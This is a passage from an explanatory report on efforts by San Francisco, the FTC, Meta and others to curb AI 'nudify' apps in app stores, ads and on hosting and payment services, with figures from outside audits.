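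The lawsuit doesn't seem to have shrunk the trade. The sites in the original complaint received over 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, and nudify sites were still getting tens of millions of visits a month in early 2026. Traffic might have grown faster without the lawsuit, but nobody has measured where the closed sites' customers went.

### San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google

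Apple and Google are much easier to find than the makers of nudify apps, and they earn a share of many of those makers' sales. The Tech Transparency Project, a US group that investigates large technology companies, reported in January 2026 that both companies' app stores offered nudify apps despite rules against them. Apple removed at least 28 that month, according to AppleInsider's *Deepfake nonconsensual porn apps are advertising in the App Store*.

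In April the Tech Transparency Project found that search suggestions in Apple's and Google's app stores led users to more nudify apps. The apps it found had a combined 483 million downloads and more than $122 million in lifetime revenue, and 31 had ratings that made them available to minors. On 19 May, a day before the FTC wrote to the nudify companies, a coalition of 55 civil society groups, including the privacy group EPIC, asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google (EPIC, 2026).

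Chiu sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google on 16 July about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. According to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify*, the apps were presented mainly as face-swapping tools, but investigators found that they could also put a person's face on an explicit picture or generate a fake nude. Chiu gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply, and warned of penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. He also asked them to stop processing payments for the developers and to check regularly for replacement apps.

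California prohibits knowingly facilitating, or recklessly aiding or abetting, the creation of nonconsensual deepfake pornography. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says Chiu told Apple and Google they had been on notice for nearly a year about processing payments for illegal purchases. He may have been referring to an August 2025 appeal. Sherman's *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) recounts that 47 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to technology and financial companies that month about nonconsensual deepfake pornography.

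His emphasis on payments could matter in court. If the city sued, Apple and Google might invoke Section 230 and argue that other people made the apps. That defence is stronger for displaying an app than for taking money for what the app sells.

Google said it had removed all five apps and had suspended hundreds with nudify features. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, Apple replied that it had removed three apps, was closing their developers' accounts, and had told four other developers to fix violations or face removal. That accounts for seven of the eight apps. Chiu's letters were warnings, like the FTC's, and not orders as the headline states.

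### What was still in the app stores

The stores' own removals are little guide to which apps remain, so the best evidence comes from outside searches of the stores. ISD's searches in June no longer turned up nudify apps, which suggested real progress even before Chiu's letters. A larger test in October had much worse results.

For the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), researchers created four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two in Apple's app store and two in Google's. One account in each store had parental controls. The researchers ran 14 searches, downloaded the first 15 apps from each, and tested them on pictures of AI-generated women. They found 135 nudify apps that the boy could download.

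Both stores had blocked searches for the most obvious words, but ordinary searches for photo and video tools still led to apps that could digitally undress people. This probably explains why ISD had found nothing in June, when it repeated its earlier searches for common nudify terms. The stores seem to have been better at blocking those terms than at removing the apps.

The 135 apps had earned $3.9 billion, by the group's figures, compared with the $122 million it reported in April. The new total appears to include general-purpose apps such as Grok, whose customers mostly pay for other things, so the increase isn't evidence that the trade grew thirtyfold in six months. Sherman, who campaigns against the stores, describes the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's revenue, but the apps earned that money and the stores take only a cut.

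Removing an app from a store also doesn't remove it from anyone's phone. Apps that Apple and Google took down during the investigation kept working on the researchers' test phones.

Many of these apps look innocent, which adds to the difficulty. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found that 109 of 155 face-swap apps could make fake nudes and that 16 more refused only some of the attempts, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*. None openly advertised itself as a nudify app, so a reviewer who looked only at names and descriptions would miss them all.

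Some developers hide an app's explicit function from reviewers. The apps in the network that *Wired* described posed as services such as language tutors and workout coaches. Each contacted a server that controlled whether the app showed the innocent version or the explicit one. Apple said the apps complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers changed the content afterwards. It removed 19, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

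Apple had tightened its rules a few weeks earlier, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. The new rules explicitly ban apps that generate nonconsensual intimate imagery and are stricter about hidden features. Apple already prohibited nudify apps, so the change will matter only if the company retests apps after approving them.

### Meta's lawsuit over CrushAI

In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the Hong Kong company behind an app called CrushAI, to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had run more than 87,000 ads across at least 135 Facebook pages. Meta sued in Hong Kong, so a judgment would come from a court where the company was based. An American agency that won in a U.S. court would have to find a way to enforce its judgment in Hong Kong.

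The lawsuit targeted one advertiser, and others kept running ads. Indicator's 2026 audit, *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, found that at least 5,909 of the ads, about half, promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta, so Meta could have recognised them. The drop from the 25,000 ads Indicator counted for 2025 doesn't show that Meta's ads problem has halved, because both counts are minimums found from outside the company and the newer one doesn't cover a full year.

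Advertising agencies make the operators harder to identify. In July 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found sexually explicit ads for AI apps that listed GatherOne, a Chinese agency and official Meta partner, as both advertiser and payer. The researchers traced the agency's owner through Chinese and Hong Kong company records, but knowing the owner doesn't reveal who makes the apps. Meta is in a better position to ask because it can require a partner to identify its clients.

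Chiu also put pressure on Meta, writing in September about 332 ads that appeared to contain AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. The Tech Transparency Project had found the ads, and his office had independently reviewed many of them. Chiu (2026) wrote in *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that 182 of the 332 ads led to apps that the group had confirmed could undress people or put them into sex videos. The group had reported 129 ads to Meta while they were still running, and Meta replied that 73 didn't break its rules. Meta had said that many ads in an earlier batch predated its new detection technology, but Chiu answered that hundreds more had since been found.

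Even a ban on an operator may not last. Meta says it banned the operator of the 400-app network in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026), but *Wired* found video ads for the apps on Facebook and Instagram in 2026. An operator with many apps and an agency to buy its ads can presumably return under another name.

### Hosts, sign-in services and payment firms

Fewer people have tested what happens when the less visible suppliers withdraw. Amazon, Cloudflare and Google appeared to serve most of the sites that Lakatos reviewed in 2025. If all three refused to deal with nudify sites, many operators would have to make changes on the same day, but they could move to other hosts and replace Google's sign-in button with an ordinary email login. No one seems to have counted how many sites close after such a withdrawal and how many are back within a week.

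These providers may not know which nudify sites they serve, which is a reason to tell them. Under California's law, a provider that keeps serving a site after receiving a detailed letter about it would find it harder to deny that it knowingly helped. The FTC could also send such letters, but it would first have to share the names of the 12 companies with the providers.

Payment firms have limited influence over nudify websites, because most of the sites in the 2024 study by Gibson and colleagues already accepted cryptocurrency. Cutting off card payments would still inconvenience some customers, probably including teenagers who have never bought cryptocurrency.

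Most of the Telegram bots that make fake nudes accept Telegram Stars, the messaging app's own currency. ISD points out that users can buy Stars through Apple's and Google's app stores. Chiu's letters asked both companies to stop processing payments for the developers of 13 apps. Stopping those payments wouldn't affect a customer who buys Stars in Telegram, which both stores allow, and spends them on a bot that neither store has reviewed.
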